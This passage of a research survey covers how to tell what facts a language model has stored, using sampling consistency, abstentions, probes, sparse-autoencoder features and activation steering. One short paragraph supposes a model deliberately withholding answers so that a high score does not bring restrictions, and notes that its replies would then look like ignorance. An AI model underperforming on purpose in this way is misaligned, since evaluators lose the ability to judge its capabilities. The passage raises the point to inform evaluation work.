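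Sampling reveals least when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that 15 further samples all agree with. Among the Qwen and Llama models tested, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. On two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia, measures based on agreement between samples detected self-consistent errors about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.36–0.54.

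That result almost follows from the definition, because the researchers had selected errors on which all the samples agreed. The result for the answer's probability is more informative, because that measure doesn't depend on comparing samples. It did little better, at 0.46–0.63, so a consistent, confident wrong answer can look the same as a recalled fact on both measures.

### A learned falsehood or an invention

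Suppose a model answers 1820 every time someone asks when Eliot, Maine, was incorporated. It may have learned the wrong year from a web page, or it may have confused the town's incorporation with Maine's statehood, which began that year. Or it may have nothing stored about Eliot and give 1820 for any unfamiliar town in Maine. The answer is a confabulation only in the last case.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulation to exclude errors learned from false text. But consistency alone can't identify a learned falsehood, because a model may also repeat the same guess.

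If the model seldom gives 1820 for other towns in Maine, searching the training text, as Ravichander and colleagues did, may find the false date. But the search can still miss the cause, because contradictory sources can lead a model to an answer that matches none of them, as Bang and colleagues point out.

If a falsehood is common on the web, models from different developers should often repeat it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This suggests that widespread misconceptions don't explain most of Qwen's self-consistent errors. But the Llama model is larger, so it may have been trained on the same falsehoods and still learned the correct facts. Tan and colleagues do not determine the cause.

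If a test avoids facts that have a popular wrong answer, the share of wrong answers stated as fact is closer to the confabulation rate. That share still includes cases where the model has stored the fact but fails to recall it.

### What an abstention can mean

A model that says it doesn't know may be right, may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it from that wording of the question, or may have learned to answer only when it is very confident. Training can change how often a model abstains without teaching or removing the facts it is asked about. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) compares models trained to express negative or positive beliefs about themselves. Those trained on a negative belief about their worth answered "I don't know" more often, by 0.8 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Such training seems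 unlikely to remove facts about history or science.

A model may also deliberately withhold an answer, for example to avoid restrictions that it has learned would follow a high score. Its replies alone may then look the same as those of a model that doesn't know the answer.

Asking for a best guess can reveal facts that a model has stored but withholds out of ordinary caution. Suppose a model abstains on 200 birthdays, then gets 30 right when the evaluator requires an answer. Random guessing would produce fewer than one right answer on average, so the model had stored nearly all of those 30. It may have stored some of the other 170 too, because a model that can't retrieve a fact with one wording may also fail to retrieve it when required to answer. A model that is deliberately withholding answers can also give false ones when told to guess.

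### Which claims replies can support

Right answers can show that a model has stored at least a certain amount, but wrong answers and abstentions can't show that it has stored nothing more. The table applies this to claims an evaluator might want to make.

| Claim | What replies can show |
|---|---|
| The model can supply 62% of these facts under these conditions | They support this directly, within the margin of error |
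| The model has stored at least 60% of these facts | They support this if the answers are hard to guess and the evaluator subtracts lucky guesses |
| The model makes up answers when it cannot know them | Unknown-by-construction questions support this |
| The model confabulates on 30% of questions about real things | A 30% rate of confident wrong answers is roughly an upper limit, because some may be failed recall or learned falsehoods |
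| The model has not stored this fact | They show only that none of the tested conditions brought it out |

All of these claims depend on the test conditions. By the WikiProfile definitions, GPT-5 knew 62% of the facts without thinking and 84% with thinking, and could supply 95% when it had the original passage. Each figure gives a different boundary for the same model's knowledge of the same facts.

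Letting models reason before they answer can change which one appears to have more knowledge. Without reasoning, GPT-4.1 recalled 66% of the WikiProfile facts and GPT-5 recalled 62%. With reasoning, GPT-5 led 84% to 77%. Both models encoded about 95% of the facts, so a reader who saw only one of these comparisons could easily mistake a difference in recall for a difference in storage.

A useful report therefore states the wordings and direction of the questions, any context in the prompt, whether thinking was on, how many answers the evaluator drew, and what counted as success. If it claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, it should also describe every method the evaluator used to try to elicit that knowledge. Another evaluator can then check a claim such as "The model failed on four wordings, with and without thinking, in 32 attempts each," and perhaps overturn it with a fifth wording.

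## Whether signals inside the model can settle the question

A model can have stored a fact and still fail every wording of the question an evaluator tries. Its reply is the last step of a long calculation, and the earlier steps may contain information that the reply leaves out. At each layer, the model turns the text it has read into long lists of numbers called *activations*, which anyone who runs an open model can record.

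A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something, such as whether the model's next answer will be right. A simple kind takes the average activations for questions the model answers correctly and subtracts the average for questions it gets wrong. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how far the question's activations lie along that direction. The classifier that picked out "Volvo Buses", an answer Gemma never wrote, was also a probe.

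A *feature* is a pattern of activations that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as text about sport. Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They can then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs (*steering*) and see whether the answer changes.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

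In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that distinguish subjects a model knows about from those it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to names such as LeBron James. Another, the "unknown" feature, responded to Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features responded this way for all four kinds of subject. The "unknown" feature also responded more often to the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff.

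Steering showed that these features affect the model's behavior. The chat version of the smaller Gemma model refused some of 100 questions about unknown subjects. When the researchers strengthened the unknown feature, it refused nearly all of them and also a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The unknown feature seems to work partly by reducing the attention that later parts of the model pay to the name, which makes facts about the subject harder to retrieve.

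The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The steering also added a pattern about twice as large as the activations themselves, so it is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one subject. It reports that switching off such a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B stopped the model from recalling facts about that subject but not about others. The rest of the network was unchanged, so most of the facts were presumably still stored, even though the model's replies would have suggested that it knew nothing about the subject. The evidence was less clear in other model families.

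### How a familiar name can lead to a made-up answer

In 2025, Anthropic described a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the assistant a question. Familiar names activate "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers strengthened the "known entity" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

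This suggests why models sometimes make things up about people whose names they recognize. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-entity features, which seems to have been enough to suppress the "can't answer" group. When the researchers weakened those features, the model declined to answer.

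The experiment explains why the model answered instead of abstaining, but it doesn't show that the model had stored none of Karpathy's papers. He has written well-known ones, so the wrong title could be a failure of recall rather than a confabulation. The explanation is also incomplete, because strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

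### Estimating what a model knows about a subject

Features for familiar names roughly divide names into known and unknown. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to estimate how much a model knows about each subject. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by a name, then trained a probe on the activations at the end of the name to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. They used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each.

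On subjects left out of training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with actual accuracy, depending on the model. For Wikipedia page views, the correlation was only 0.25–0.32. This comparison probably understates how useful popularity is, because a few extremely popular pages can distort a correlation based on raw page views. When Gottesman and Geva put page views on a logarithmic scale, the correlation for biographies written by Vicuna 13B was 0.65, against 0.66 for the probe. The probe did better than the logarithmic measure in every other test.

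Their most relevant experiment concerned facts that a model had stopped giving. They trained Llama 2 7B further on text about one subject at a time, which often made it worse at answering questions about other subjects. They then examined 85 of these other subjects, for which average accuracy had fallen from 50% to 24% but the probe's score had barely changed. They copied the model's internal state for each subject from a middle layer to a point near the end, skipping most of the later layers. This restored average accuracy to within about one percentage point of its original level.

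The model had therefore kept most of those facts, and its ordinary replies were misleading. The copying is much stronger evidence of this than the probe because it made the model produce the right answers. Copying had similarly produced right answers when Biran and colleagues repaired failed chain questions. The probe result is weaker because the researchers had chosen the 85 subjects for probe scores that had not fallen, and the extra training may have changed the middle layers very little.

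### From a subject to a single fact

A model can know about a subject without having stored a particular fact about it. A probe might correctly predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon, but Gottesman and Geva point out that this doesn't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended.

In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) found that Gemma 2 2B got some facts right and others wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 subjects, so they trained a probe on individual facts, such as the director of *Inception*. The probe classified 82% of facts correctly, compared with 51% for a random baseline.

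Their labels made the task easier than it sounds. They called a fact known if most of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, so the model could almost never state a fact and still be labeled as knowing it. They called a fact forgotten if most of the tokens were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary, and left out everything in between. The score also depended on the prompt, falling to 76% when a question came before the statement and to 65% when other facts about the same subject did.

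Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe works on kinds of question it was not trained on. They trained probes on TriviaQA for six open models, using activations from the end of each question, before the model began to answer. The comparison classifier saw only the question, converted to numbers by a separate OpenAI text model. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B.

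| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Which country won an Olympic event | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| A notable person's year of birth | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| School maths problems | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The probe generalized to new factual questions better than the comparison classifier did, so it must have picked up something about the model itself. But it predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and a lucky or well-informed guess counts as correct even if the model hasn't stored the fact. The probe did best on the countries of cities, which are easy to guess. On birth years, which are closer to a recall-only question, its AUROC was only 0.71.

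### What a probe may have learned instead

Some of the extreme scores in that study suggest that fame plays a part. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers were about people such as Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Its wrong answer for A. A. Milne's birth year, 1892 instead of 1882, also scored very high. Its answer for the birth year of the actor Jim Carter scored very low, though it was correct.

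A probe can also learn which topics or types of question a model is good at. To measure this, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict whether a Llama model would answer correctly. The classifier used the output of a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters), which was given the questions but nothing from the Llama model. The table gives AUROCs on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. In the "new topics" columns, the training and test questions come from different subject areas.

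| What the predictor uses | 8B, same topics | 8B, new topics | 70B, same topics | 70B, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| The model's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Output probabilities, after asking for a one-word answer | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

On familiar topics, the probe did little better than a classifier given only the question. On new topics, the probe's score fell sharply, though it still beat the question-only classifier by a wide margin. The probe therefore captured some information about the model, but much less than its original score suggested. Output probabilities, which don't require access to activations, did slightly better than the probe on new topics for both model sizes.

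Recent studies don't always test this kind of transfer. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) covers newer small models, including Qwen3.5-9B, but trains a separate probe for every combination of model and dataset. A probe's good score could therefore come partly from patterns specific to that dataset.

### Wrong answers that look like recall

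Even a probe that responds to something in the model may not distinguish a stored fact from a related association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. He was born in Honolulu, but the model is drawing on an association it learned because Obama and Chicago are often mentioned together. A model that says the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland may not be drawing on anything it learned about her.

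To separate these cases, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They called an error *associated* if the blocking changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average right answer. About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were associated, rising to about 29% for the most popular subjects. They then tested how well several signals separated right answers from each type of error.

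| Signal | AUROC for other errors | AUROC for associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probe did well on errors with no strong link to the subject, but page views alone did nearly as well. The probe was much less reliable on associated errors, though still better than the other two signals, which were no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on what it has learned, not whether its answer is true. This matches the Karpathy example, in which a familiar name was enough to trigger an answer.

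The difference also affected how well Llama learned to refuse questions. When the researchers trained it to refuse questions where its errors had not involved a strong association, it refused 82% of new questions of that type. When they did the same with errors that had involved one, the refusal rate was only 33%.

### Labels that come from replies

Researchers usually label a probe's training facts as known or unknown based on the model's replies, so the labels have the same ambiguity that the probe is supposed to resolve. A fact that the model has stored but fails to recall is labeled unknown, and one that it guesses correctly is labeled known. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they needed only a reasonable separation between the two groups.

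Suppose a model fails to give 1,000 facts but has stored 50 of them. A probe that is right 82% of the time for both stored and missing facts would correctly flag 41 of the 50 as stored. It would also wrongly flag 171 of the other 950, so only about 19% of the flagged facts would be stored. Even that figure assumes the probe works as well on facts the model can't recall as on the easier examples used to test it. A high score is therefore a reason to try more wordings, but a high or low score by itself is only weak evidence of whether the model has stored the fact.

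Invented names provide some labels that don't depend on the model's replies. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as unknown subjects and names such as "Harry Potter" as known ones. A probe trained on such extremes could learn to recognise only fame or the style of the invented names. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third class to its probe, alongside true and false, for statements the model has no information about, but a researcher still has to find reliable examples for that class.

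The best labels would come from controlled training, in which researchers choose which facts go into a model's training data. They could then test the probe on facts that were in the data but that the model fails to produce, and on similar facts that were not in the data.

### Whether the outputs already contain the signal

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without revealing anything that the output probabilities don't already show. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes on two small models chose the right option more often than the models did. That comparison uses only the model's final choice and ignores how close the other options were in probability.

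In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 logic questions, half with the answer yes and half no, and it said yes every time. A probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. The model was just too biased towards yes, and adjusting the cut-off for that gap raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage almost disappeared (0.99 against 0.98).

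Villuri and colleagues argue that most of the "hidden knowledge" in earlier work is already in the output probabilities. Their main experiment doesn't establish this for stored facts, because the prompt contained everything needed to answer. The *Inside-Out* experiment did test stored facts, and its probe ranked answers better than the output probabilities did. A badly placed cut-off can't explain the difference. But an evaluator should still try the output probabilities first, since they take less work to use and sometimes perform just as well.

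### What access an evaluator needs

Training a probe requires the model's activations and a set of labelled questions, which can be small. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got robust results from as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of about 48,500. Collecting activations took most of their computing time, about 60 hours on a high-end graphics processor for the larger models and 100 hours on a less powerful one for the smaller models.

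Studying features also requires a sparse autoencoder for that particular model. Ferrando and colleagues could use public ones for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but training a new one is expensive. Steering and copying activations also require permission to change the model's calculations while it runs, as does causal tracing, which Saynova and colleagues used to compare recall with guesswork.

An outside evaluator can do all this with an open model but usually not with a closed one. Some developers of closed models share output probabilities, but they normally keep activations private. The evaluator would need to work inside the company or have its staff run the tests. The staff could, for example, run a probe on the evaluator's private questions and return only the scores.

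The evaluator would then need to check those scores, for example by mixing in questions about obscure facts that first became public after the model's training cutoff. The share of these that score as known gives a false-alarm rate for the probe.
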